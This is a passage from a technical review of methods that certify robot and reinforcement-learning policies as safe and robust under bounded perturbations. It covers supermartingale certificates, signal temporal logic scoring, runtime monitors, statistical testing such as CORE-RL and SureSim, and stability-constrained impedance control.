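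The certified rates apply only to the tested patches and textures, and a different patch could make more checks fail. The rates also leave out episodes that passed every check but failed at the task. Such episodes would be direct evidence against the further condition.

The rates are surprisingly high for α = 0.5. If no two scores are equal and the test episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, only about half should pass. The test episodes must have been easier to pass for some reason, so the calibration is a poor guide to how often certificates will be issued elsewhere. This does not affect the two theorems, which hold for any τ.

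On a real robot arm, the π₀.₅ model completed a pick-and-place task in nine of ten trials without an attack and in four of ten with a patch. With CertVLA it completed six, three of them with a certificate. Ten trials are too few to measure the improvement well, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for six successes in ten trials is 26 to 88 per cent.

The number of model calls may be a serious obstacle. With K masks, the algorithm needs one call for the unmasked image and up to K + 1 for each anchor. For K = 64, as in some of the tests, this is 66 calls if the first anchor passes and as many as 4,161 if every anchor fails at its last check. If the calls run one after another at 0.1 seconds each, a query would take between about 7 seconds and 7 minutes. Running many calls in parallel would reduce the time but not the total computation. Using fewer masks requires larger ones to cover the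 same patch, and larger masks hide more of the scene. In the tests, both success and certified success fell as the masks grew.

The size limit is also in pixels, while a sticker has a fixed size in centimetres. When a camera on the robot's wrist halves its distance to the sticker, the sticker's width in the image roughly doubles. A sticker that is within the limit at the start of a task may therefore exceed it just before the robot grasps the object, and the certificate no longer applies from that point on.

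## Certifying safety and goal-reaching over time

A robot that passes every CertVLA check can still fail to lift the cup. A temporal specification constrains the trajectory itself. Safety means the state never enters an unsafe region. Reach-avoid means it reaches a target region without entering the unsafe region first. Stability means it settles in the target region and stays there.

A high certified return does not guarantee that a policy is safe or reaches its goal. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses a driving simulation in which a car earns 0.5 for driving fast, 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane and −1 for an unsafe state, which is a collision or a near miss. Suppose these rewards apply at every step and the episode continues after a near miss. A car that drives fast for 20 steps and has one near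 miss earns 9. A slow car that keeps to the rightmost lane over the same 20 steps and has no collisions or near misses earns 2. A guaranteed return of at least 8 would therefore hold for the first car but not the second, although only the second is safe.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik argue that attacks are rare, so losing efficiency under attack matters little compared with crashing. They also say that smoothing methods certify only unchanged actions or rewards. That claim is too strong, because Policy Smoothing can also bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state in a finite episode, although the bound weakens as the attacker's total budget grows.

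### Writing and scoring a requirement

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's distance to a wall. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold. The operator G[a,b] means "always between times a and b", and F[a,b] means "eventually between times a and b", so "within k steps" is F[0,k]. The operators can be nested. For example, G[0,1000] F[0,50] (at the charger) requires that from every step up to step 1,000, the robot is at the charger within 50 steps. A third operator, "until", expresses reach-avoid requirements, which require the robot to stay safe until it reaches the target.

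STL also has a scored version, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents alongside the true-or-false one. The statement "v is at least c" scores v − c, and "both A and B" takes the lower of the two scores. In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), "always" takes the lowest score in its time window and "eventually" takes the highest. An STL specification could, for example, require a robot to always stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and to come within 0.2 metres of its goal within three steps.

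| Step | Distance to wall | Wall score | Distance to goal | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

"Always" gives 0.1 for the wall and "eventually" gives 0.15 for the goal, so the whole requirement scores 0.1. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive score means the trajectory meets the requirement and a negative score means it does not. Here the robot would still meet the requirement if every distance were off by less than 0.1 metres. But this margin applies to a single trajectory, and a certificate has to show that the score is positive for every trajectory the disturbances allow, or positive with at least some stated probability.

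### A function that limits the chance of failure

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, prove reach-avoid requirements without following trajectories at all. They look for a function V, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, that gives every state a number. To certify a success probability of p, V must meet four conditions:

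1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value at the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, V must be at least 20 on the unsafe states. This limits the probability of failure because V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most £1 and loses on average with every bet. If the gambler stopped on reaching £20 and did so in more than 5 per cent of games, the average holding would exceed £1, which is impossible because the average cannot rise. The robot cannot enter the unsafe region without V reaching 20, so it does so with probability at most 1/20.

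The fixed decrease ε prevents the robot from wandering forever. Since V starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, it takes at most 1/ε steps on average before the robot reaches the target or V reaches 20. The robot therefore reaches the target safely at least 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee has no time limit, but each condition concerns at most one step, so the method avoids the growth over many steps that made CAROL's boxes less useful.

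For example, suppose a robot starts at cell 2 of a walkway, with its target at cell 0 and a drop at cell 5. At each step it moves one cell towards the target with probability 0.8 and slips one cell back with probability 0.2. The function V = 3^(s − 2), where s is the cell number, meets the conditions.

| Cell | V | Expected V at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0.11 | |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
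| 2 (start) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 5 (drop) | 27 | |

The robot therefore falls with probability at most 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. The exact probability is 1.5 per cent. The certificate also covers a range of changed dynamics, because the same function still decreases on average at every cell if the slip probability rises but stays below 0.25, even if an attacker varies it from step to step.

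### Learning and checking the function

For a neural-network policy, Žikelić and colleagues train V as a second network. They first train the policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target region and −1 in the unsafe region. A learner then adjusts both networks to meet the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier checks that the conditions hold over the whole state space.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because no simple formula gives the average output of a network over random noise. The verifier divides the possible noise values into intervals, bounds V on each by interval bound propagation, and weights the bounds by probability. It does this only on a grid of states. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, it is enough for V to fall by more than τK on average at the grid points, where

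K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the state by τ changes V by at most L_V τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. Kτ is the sum of the two bounds on the change in V.

If the check fails, the learner trains again on the failing states, and the verifier uses a finer grid. The loop ends when V passes. If V hasn't passed after three hours, the loop stops and the answer is "unknown".

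Žikelić and colleagues ran tests on three tasks, using an older kind of certificate as a comparison. That certificate proves only that the policy will eventually reach the target, so they worked out what it implied about safety afterwards.

| Task | Certified success, new method | Certified success, older certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system with limited control | 93.3% | 83.4% |
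| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering past two obstacles | 90.4% | None |

In a second experiment, the policies had 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100. With these policies fixed, the search found no certificate in any task. When it could also change the policy, it certified a probability of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacles, but still found no certificate for the pendulum. The 96.7 per cent is higher than the result when the search started from the better-trained policy, so the certified probability evidently depends on how well the search for V goes as well as on how safe the policy is.

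### How one certificate absorbs several disturbances

The theorem assumes random noise with a known distribution, so it does not directly cover an attacker. But the argument that extends the check from grid points to the states between them can also allow for worst-case errors. Suppose V falls on average by at least ε + m wherever the fourth condition applies, which is m more than the condition requires. The certificate then remains valid as long as the errors raise V at the next state by no more than m.

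An error of size ρ in the next state raises V by at most L_V ρ. An action error of size a moves the next state by at most L_f a, where L_f now measures only how sharply the next state changes with the action. An observation error of size o is equivalent to an action error of size at most L_π o. The example column uses m = 0.1, L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 5.

| Disturbance | Largest rise in V | Largest tolerated error | Example |
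|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | L_V ρ | m/L_V | 0.05 |
| Action | L_V L_f a | m/(L_V L_f) | 0.05 |
| Observation | L_V L_f L_π o | m/(L_V L_f L_π) | 0.01 |

If all three occur together, they share the spare decrease:

L_V (ρ + L_f a + L_f L_π o) ≤ m.

In the example, errors of 0.02 in the next state, 0.01 in the action and 0.004 in the observation would use up all of m.

These limits apply per step, and the errors can occur at every step of an episode of any length. An adaptive adversary gains nothing by waiting for a vulnerable state, because the condition holds wherever it is needed. Unlike with Policy Smoothing, the attacker may even see the current noise before choosing the errors, since the limit on the rise in V holds for each possible noise value. However, the certificate is valid only if the disturbed state stays inside the region the verifier has checked. Verification also requires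 a margin of τK on top of m. With the constants above, and L_f = 1 for changes in the state as well, K is 14, so a grid with τ = 0.001 adds 0.014 to the required margin.

Raising the certified probability reduces the error that can be tolerated. For p = 0.95, V has to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 20 in the unsafe region. If the starting states and the unsafe region are a distance D apart, L_V must be at least 19/D, so L_V = 2, as in the example, requires a distance of at least 9.5. At a starting state outside the target, V is at most 1 and cannot fall below 0, so m is less than 1. The tolerated error in the next state is therefore below D/19. For a robot that starts a metre from a drop, this limit is about 5 centimetres per step, or about 1 centimetre for p = 0.99. Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the state space would allow larger errors where V is flat.

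*SPoRt* (2025) extends a failure bound to changed dynamics differently, by multiplying the original bound by a factor for each step. If every factor is 1.01, a 1 per cent bound grows to about 2.7 per cent after 100 steps and reaches 100 per cent before step 500. The margin m gives a guarantee that does not weaken with time, but it requires a certificate for the original system. *SPoRt* starts from a statistical bound instead and needs no model.

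### When one part of the environment changes

A wet floor may make a robot's motion completely unpredictable in one place and leave it unchanged everywhere else. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to reuse a certificate after such a change. The method requires knowing where the dynamics changed, but not how.

Their example is a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. One of its policies takes it from room 4 to room 5 with a certified success probability of 88 per cent, so V is at least 8.3 at the walls. Now an obstacle appears in room 2. The robot has no need to go there, but it might slip into the room by accident. If v is the lowest value of V anywhere in room 2, the robot enters the room with probability at most 1/v. VeRecycle treats every such visit as a failure, which gives a new guarantee of

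min(p, 1 − 1/v).

In the example, the new guarantee is 70 per cent, which corresponds to v = 3.3. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same V cannot support a higher guarantee that holds for every possible change, because the robot might get stuck in the room. If v is 1 or less, no useful guarantee remains.

Interval bound propagation finds v quickly. Across 63 combinations of policies and changed rooms, VeRecycle was about a thousand times faster than training a new certificate, which took 919 seconds on average. Its guarantee depends on the old certificate. When V was high in every room except the starting and target rooms, VeRecycle guaranteed 65 per cent on average, compared with 53 per cent for certificates trained from scratch. Many certificates were needlessly low in rooms the robot rarely visits, because the original task did not require them to be high there. For these, retraining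 the old certificate gave a better guarantee but took much longer.

VeRecycle works best when the robot has other routes. To get from room 0 to room 8, the robot follows a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. Its original route passes through room 2, so the change reduces the guarantee for that route to zero. VeRecycle updates all the certificates and, without retraining, finds a route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 with a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 34 per cent.

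The spare decrease m covers small changes everywhere, while VeRecycle covers arbitrary changes in a few places. One certificate can cover both kinds of change if m absorbs the errors outside the region of arbitrary change and the formula above accounts for visits to that region.

### Monitoring a certificate in use

Neither method helps if nobody knows that the dynamics have changed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests a certificate while the robot is running. The monitor needs no model of the real environment. It observes V along a single trajectory and raises an alarm when V has fallen more slowly than chance is likely to explain.

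The monitor bets against the certificate, starting with a wealth of 1. At each step it stakes part of its wealth, gaining if V fell by less than the certificate requires on average and losing if V fell by more. As long as the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can gain on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the same inequality that limits V therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, however long the robot runs.

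In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill towards a target in steps of 0.01, slipping back by the same distance with probability 0.25. V is the distance to the target. If the monitor stakes half its wealth at each step, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected wealth stays constant at the certified slip probability. If the true slip probability is 0.5, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If it is 0.3, even the best constant stake takes about 470 steps.

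Small violations were hard to detect in the tests. Each row gives the number of runs out of 50 that had an alarm and, if at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations. The "uniform" monitor gives all recent observations equal weight when it chooses its stake, and the "spatial" monitor gives more weight to those made near the current state.

| Change | Uniform monitor | Spatial monitor |
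|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% more heat | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% more heat | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Controller output 5% weaker | 19 | 16 |
| Controller output 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building example, the condition failed only in some states, and the effect of these failures averaged out over the whole run, so the uniform monitor did not detect them. The 5 per cent loss of controller output violated the condition at every step, yet most runs ended without an alarm. In tests of neural certificates with changed dynamics, the spatial monitor raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs and the uniform monitor in 11 per cent.

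The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds. An alarm shows that the original proof probably no longer applies, but it does not prove that the robot is unsafe, since another function may satisfy the conditions that V no longer does.

### Continuous time and joint training

Certificates like these check the state only at discrete time steps, so a fast robot could cross a narrow unsafe region between two steps. The time steps can also distort the dynamics. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a quantity that decays continuously at a rate of 0.5 per second. A simulation with one-second steps halves it at each step, which is equivalent to a continuous decay rate of 0.69 per second.

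Their certificate replaces the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change. For a single quantity with average speed f and noise of strength g, this is

f · V′ + ½ g² · V″,

which must be negative outside the target. The second term describes the effect of noise, which can be surprising. A quantity that grows at a rate of 0.4 shrinks to zero if it also has random fluctuations proportional to its size with a strength above 0.89. An analysis that ignored the noise would call this system unstable.

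The certificate can also prove that the system stays in the target. If V is at least 0.9 on the target's boundary and falls to 0.09 somewhere inside, and V's expected rate of change is negative in between, the system eventually stays in the target with probability at least 1 − 0.09/0.9, or 90 per cent. Combined with a reach-avoid guarantee of 95 per cent, this means the system reaches the target safely and eventually stays there with probability at least 85 per cent. Neustroev and colleagues certified given policies for two systems with two-dimensional states, one of them an inverted pendulum. Each check took about 15 to 21 seconds, and training took between 3 and 11 checks on average.

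In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train the policy and a continuous-time certificate together. They divide the state space into cells, bound the violation of each condition over every cell, and train both networks to reduce the sum of these bounds. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is proved, so no separate verifier is needed. During training, the algorithm splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions comfortably.

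They used this method to certify a success probability of 95 per cent for four systems. The most realistic was a model of NASA's XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to go from near-hover to forward flight under random disturbances. Its motion has three dimensions in this model. Training took about 23 hours and ended with 167,411 cells. All four systems succeeded in every simulated run, so 95 per cent was probably a cautious bound.

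### TASC: safety from camera images

All these policies receive the state as a few numbers. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik use an algorithm called TASC to certify policies that receive camera images. In their policy, one network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from the image, and another chooses an action from those estimates. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, bound propagation gives a box that contains every possible position estimate. A second calculation finds every action the policy might choose for an estimate in that box.

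TASC starts from a known state in a deterministic simulator and tries larger and larger values of ε. For each value, it searches the tree of possible trajectories, as CROP does, but it looks for unsafe states instead of the lowest total reward. It rejects ε as soon as a branch reaches an unsafe state. TASC can stop at any time and return the largest ε it has certified so far.

The experiments covered a motorway, a two-way road and a motorway exit, over horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. TASC explored less than 5 per cent of the tree at five steps and less than 0.001 per cent at 15 steps. The search was limited to 500 nodes, which would always be a tiny share of a 15-step tree, because five possible actions at each step give about 30 billion trajectories. The search rarely reached this limit, which is better evidence of its efficiency than the percentages are.

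Policies trained normally or only on attacked images had no useful certificates. Training with proven bounds worked better. The most consistent method applied the bounds to the whole policy and trained the first network to estimate positions accurately under attack.

TASC could also cover replaced actions if its search followed every action the attacker can force at each node, as well as those the policy might choose, but the tree would grow much faster. TASC's certificates are also limited to one starting situation and at most 15 steps, and they assume that the other drivers behave exactly as in the simulator.

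### Known dynamics and few dimensions

A common objection to supermartingale certificates is that they require knowing the dynamics, including the noise distribution, while reinforcement learning usually doesn't. TASC weakens this requirement because it can run a simulator instead of using equations, but the simulator must be deterministic and correct.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats unknown physical parameters as part of the state, much as Zouitine and colleagues do for slowly changing dynamics. A single certificate can then cover every parameter value in a stated range. In their example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90, and two unknown parameters affect each step. No policy will succeed if the parameters push the walk backwards harder than the controller can push it forwards, so the algorithm divides the parameter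 range into values where it can prove success and values where it can prove that success is impossible.

Their implementation requires polynomial dynamics, and the tests used only random walks. The controller may also use the true parameter values to choose an action, which a robot can't do when the weight of its cup is unknown. For a fixed policy that ignores the parameters, the method could still prove that one certificate covers all the parameter values.

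These replies, like the margin m, replace exact dynamics with a range of possible dynamics, which is a much weaker requirement. Someone still has to justify the range, and the monitor can only give evidence that it is wrong.

The number of dimensions is a harder problem. With m = 0.1 and K = 14, a grid that uses all the spare decrease needs about 20,000 points for a two-dimensional state with each component between 0 and 1, and about 5 trillion for a five-dimensional one. Adaptive cells help considerably, as Kong and colleagues found when certifying given systems at 95 per cent. The last four rows use the same kind of random process in different numbers of dimensions.

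| System | Time, Neustroev and colleagues' method | Time, Kong and colleagues' method | Cells, Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 9,227 |
| Random process, 2 dimensions | 54 seconds | 14 seconds | 607 |
| Random process, 3 dimensions | Out of memory | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Random process, 4 dimensions | Not tried | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
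| Random process, 5 dimensions | Not tried | 32 hours | 342,208 |

Even the simulated Hopper, with 11 measurements, is well beyond this range. For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at random states. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension of the state, and checking a ten-dimensional system with a million samples took 94 seconds. With near certainty, the conditions fail on at most 0.013 per cent of the state space.

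That does not bound the probability of failure, because the proof requires the conditions to hold everywhere the robot might go. A region can also be wide in every dimension and still take up little of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube that spans 40 per cent of the range in each dimension has only about 0.01 per cent of the volume. The robot might pass through such a region often, and an attacker could steer it there.

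In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) propose getting the certificate from reinforcement learning itself. If the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the target, and stays there once it arrives, the value of a state rises on average as the agent approaches the target. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls on average. They prove that this works for a wide class of temporal specifications, given a suitable reward and a policy that meets the specification with probability 1. Ordinary policy evaluation could then replace the special search for V.

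The tests so far cover only small grid worlds, where the values can be computed exactly. A network's estimate of the value would still have to be checked over the whole state space, which is harder for long tasks. If the agent needs up to H steps on average to reach the target, the guaranteed decrease is (1 − γ)γ^(H − 1). With γ = 0.99 and H = 100 this is 0.0037, so for the same Lipschitz constants, the grid used for this check would have to be 27 times finer in every dimension than for a decrease of 0.1.

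## What deployment demands of a certificate

A certificate helps a robot's operator only if it describes the policy the robot actually runs. It must also fit the time available for each decision, work with whatever access the certifier has, and cover disturbances that someone can measure on the real robot.

### Certifying one policy and running another

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so the robot has to run that policy for the certificate to apply. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, shows why an engineer may prefer not to run it. Four simulated robots must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each sees a 5 × 5 window in which zeros and ones mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. With ordinary PPO training, 95.8 per cent of the robots reached their goals, but only 2.5 per cent did under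 the worst of 21 attacks and sensor faults.

Ahmed's best policy trained on attacked observations, with an extra term that rewards a large certified radius. Its success rate was 95.0 per cent without an attack and 77.5 per cent in the worst case. Smoothing any of the policies with noise of σ = 0.1 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent. Ahmed therefore chose the unsmoothed policy for deployment and used the certificate only to check how smooth the policy is. The certificate would not have covered an attack that changes all 75 inputs by 0.2 anyway, because such an attack has an ℓ₂ norm of 1.73 and the average certified radius was 0.141.

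The evidence for the deployed policy is therefore its performance under attack, and these tests may have missed stronger attacks. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to a one-step attack of size 0.2. A ten-step attack of the same size, which should be stronger, left the same PPO policy with 72.5 per cent success even in the worst of five runs.

Smoothing need not reduce performance this much if agents train under noise, as Sun and colleagues' agents did. Ahmed's agents collected their training data from clean observations.

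This task also allows a much simpler certificate. The true inputs are all 0 or 1, so rounding each input to the nearer of the two undoes every attack that changes each input by less than 0.5. The PPO policy would then take the same actions as it does without an attack and keep its 95.8 per cent. Rounding cannot help when a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, because this changes a 0 to a 1. Ahmed gives this fault as a reason for studying robustness, but a certificate for small changes does not cover it. Ahmed also rules out preprocessing such as rounding and defends the policy through training alone.

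### Fitting the control cycle

A certificate computed before deployment, such as a return certificate, takes no time while the robot runs. A certificate for each action must be ready before the robot takes that action. CARRL computes one in under a millisecond for a small network, but CertVLA needs dozens to thousands of model calls per query.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it takes to smooth a large model. In theory the method covers robots that choose from a list of commands, such as opening a gripper, because each command can serve as a class. The experiments instead certified that LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, would refuse harmful requests when an attacker altered the image. The times below are for four A100 graphics processors. The last column is the radius if every noisy copy gives the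 same answer and the certifier accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

| Noisy copies | Time | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 seconds | 1.13σ |
| 100 | 2.8 seconds | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 38 seconds | 2.46σ |

The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. This agrees with an approximate formula by Seferis and colleagues, in which n copies give a fraction 1 − 1.64z/√n of the ideal radius. For their error rate, z is 3.29, so the fraction is 46 per cent for 100 copies and 95 per cent for 10,000.

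A robot arm that needs a new command every millisecond would miss 2,800 commands while waiting 2.8 seconds for 100 copies. A robot that makes one decision every few seconds could wait, but the certificate would apply to an image that is 2.8 seconds old. More processors would shorten the wait, because the copies can run in parallel.

### CORE-RL: testing a sealed policy

Bound propagation needs the network's weights, but the vendor in CORE-RL keeps them secret. GS and colleagues are thinking of buyers such as telephone companies, which may soon run radio networks with policies from several vendors.

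The buyer runs whole episodes in its own simulator and counts failures. An episode fails if the robot does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Both conditions matter because a policy can pass a test of safety alone while failing its task. In one test task, a simulated ant has to run without going too fast. Without noise, a policy trained with PPO exceeded the safety budget in 97.5 per cent of episodes. With random observation errors of 5 per cent, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 86 per cent of episodes, apparently because it could hardly run.

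The first stage of CORE-RL has no noise and is meant to catch vendors who ignored one of the buyer's requirements in training. The second stage adds errors to the observations, the actions or both, at levels of 0, 5 and 10 per cent of each variable's range, giving nine settings each for Gaussian and uniform noise. A third grid uses what GS and colleagues call adversarial noise, at levels up to 0.06. For a simulated car, they also changed the mass, friction, action delay and layout of the surroundings.

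The settings in which a policy passes form its operating domain. To use this domain, the buyer has to measure its own sensor and motor errors and find the matching setting. Some faults have no matching setting. For example, random noise on the action does not represent a worn motor that always delivers four fifths of its torque.

### How many episodes a test needs

A policy that fails 5 per cent of the time has probability 0.95ᴺ of completing N independent episodes without a failure. This probability first falls below 10 per cent at N = 45, so CORE-RL needs 45 episodes without a failure for 90 per cent confidence. If the buyer wants the same confidence in all nine settings together, the settings must split the allowed error of 10 per cent equally. Each then gets 1.1 per cent and needs 88 episodes without a failure, or 792 in total.

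When some episodes fail, CORE-RL uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures in N episodes is exactly δ, the allowed error. GS and colleagues calculate the following requirements for a single setting at 90 per cent confidence.

| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Failure rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
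| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy with a true failure rate of 4.4 per cent needs thousands of episodes to prove that the rate is below 5 per cent. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper–Pearson for tests with two outcomes because, unlike the usual normal approximation, it is valid for any number of episodes. After 20 episodes without a failure, the normal approximation gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error, while Clopper–Pearson gives an upper bound of 10.9 per cent at 90 per cent confidence.

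GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This would invalidate the bound, which assumes that the buyer fixes the number of episodes, N, in advance. Suppose the buyer accepts a policy after 45 episodes with no failures, after 77 with at most one, or after 105 with at most two. A policy that fails 5 per cent of the time then has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to about 18 per cent, from 10 per cent with a single check. Dividing the allowed error among the three checks would make the bound valid again.

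### Which policies passed, and where

GS and colleagues trained one policy per task with each of four algorithms and ran 10,000 episodes per setting. Two of the algorithms, PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), optimize only reward. The other two are "Lagrangian" versions of these, which add a penalty that grows while the safety cost is too high. The car and a simpler "point" robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate without noise, and a policy passes if this is at most 5 per cent.

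| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian passed, and only for the ant and the point robot. The point robot's operating domain included random action errors of up to 10 per cent but none of the random observation errors on the grid. Gaussian observation errors of 5 per cent raised its failure rate from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent. The ant was more sensitive to action errors. At 5 per cent it passed with uniform noise but failed with Gaussian noise.

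Close to the threshold, sampling error can decide whether a policy passes. On the car, TRPO-Lagrangian failed the test without noise, with an upper bound of 5.10 per cent, but passed with Gaussian action errors of 5 per cent, where the bound was 4.93 per cent. The difference between the bounds is smaller than the sampling error, so there is no good reason for the car's operating domain to exclude motors without action errors.

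The car also passed in all three settings with a five-step delay and failed in all three without one, although GS and colleagues describe it as unreliable under delay. This difference is probably real. With the delay, the car earned about a fifth less reward but exceeded the safety budget less often. Changes of 25 per cent in mass and friction had little effect. A mild change of layout raised the failure rate from 4.6 to 18.9 per cent.

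The verdicts depend heavily on the safety budget. GS and colleagues set it at 100, four times the cost limit used in training. For the point robot under adversarial noise, the average upper bound was 3.3 per cent with this budget, 19.9 per cent with a budget of 50 and 47.5 per cent with a budget of 25.

CORE-RL's guarantees on reward are much less useful. The point robot earned 21.7 on average, but the guaranteed average was −278. The formula subtracts from the observed average a margin proportional to the assumed range of possible rewards. The margin here was about 300, which implies an assumed range of about 20,000. If the buyer could justify a range of 100, the margin would be 1.5.

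### Does a tested failure rate deserve the name?

A passing result from CORE-RL applies only to random noise in one simulator, at the noise levels on the grid, and to the version of the program that the buyer tested. If the vendor updates the program, the buyer has to test it again. Detecting wear on the robot would require runtime monitoring, which can miss small changes.

Even the grid called adversarial does not bound the damage a worst-case disturbance could do. The point robot failed in 25.2 per cent of episodes under uniform observation errors of 5 per cent, but in 2.9 per cent under "adversarial" observation errors of 0.06. If both limits use the same scale, a worst-case attacker allowed errors of 0.06 could copy any of the random errors, so it would cause at least as many failures. Either the scales differ, or the adversary was far from the worst case. GS and colleagues do not describe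 any search for the most harmful errors.

A buyer can obtain a worst-case proof without access to the model by adding Gaussian noise to each observation before sending it to the vendor's program, then applying the formula of Kumar and colleagues, which needs only the results of the noisy episodes. A defender of statistical testing could still object that such a proof is too weak to be useful.

The proof gives only a weak guarantee here. With Gaussian observation noise of 5 per cent, the point robot succeeds in at least 60 per cent of episodes. The formula guarantees only 23 per cent against an attacker whose budget for the whole episode equals one standard deviation of this noise. An error of 0.16 per cent of one measurement's range, repeated for 1,000 steps, would use up that budget. Less noise would raise the success rate but shrink the budget that the formula covers.

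CORE-RL's result can fairly be called a certificate if its statement includes the noise distribution and the simulator. A buyer worried about ordinary sensor noise learns more from it than from a worst-case guarantee of 23 per cent, but one who expects an attacker should not rely on it.

### From the simulator to the real robot

The same statistical methods work on a real robot, but real trials are expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies run only 20 to 40. Even 40 trials without a failure are too few to show with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Simulations alone can give a biased estimate, because simulated lighting, friction and contact between objects differ from reality.

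The SureSim method pairs each real trial with a simulation of the same scene and runs many more scenes only in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate is the average result of the extra simulations plus the average difference, real minus simulated, in the pairs. Suppose the policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulations. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the robot and 75 per cent in simulation. The estimate is then 80 + (60 − 75) = 65 per cent, with a confidence interval that allows for errors in both averages.

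In the experiments, SureSim needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials to produce an equally tight interval. It helps only if the simulator predicts individual trials well. In the example, once the robot and simulator disagree in about a quarter of the pairs, the differences vary as much as the real results do, and the simulations add almost nothing. The guarantee also requires the tested scenes to be drawn at random from the conditions in which the robot will work.

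### Building stability into the controller

The designer of a controller can get a deductive proof instead of testing the controller afterwards. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) does this for a Franka Research 3 robot arm. The arm moves as if a spring and a damper were pulling its hand towards a planned path. Reinforcement learning is used to choose the path and how the stiffness K and damping D change during the movement. Stiffening a stretched spring adds energy, so a bad stiffness schedule can make the arm swing more and more widely.

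For motion in one direction with effective mass H, the arm is stable if there is a number α > 0 such that, at all times,

D ≥ αH and K̇ + αḊ ≤ 2αK,

where a dot denotes a rate of change. The experiments used α = 0.05. With constant damping, a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre may therefore grow by at most 20 newtons per metre each second.

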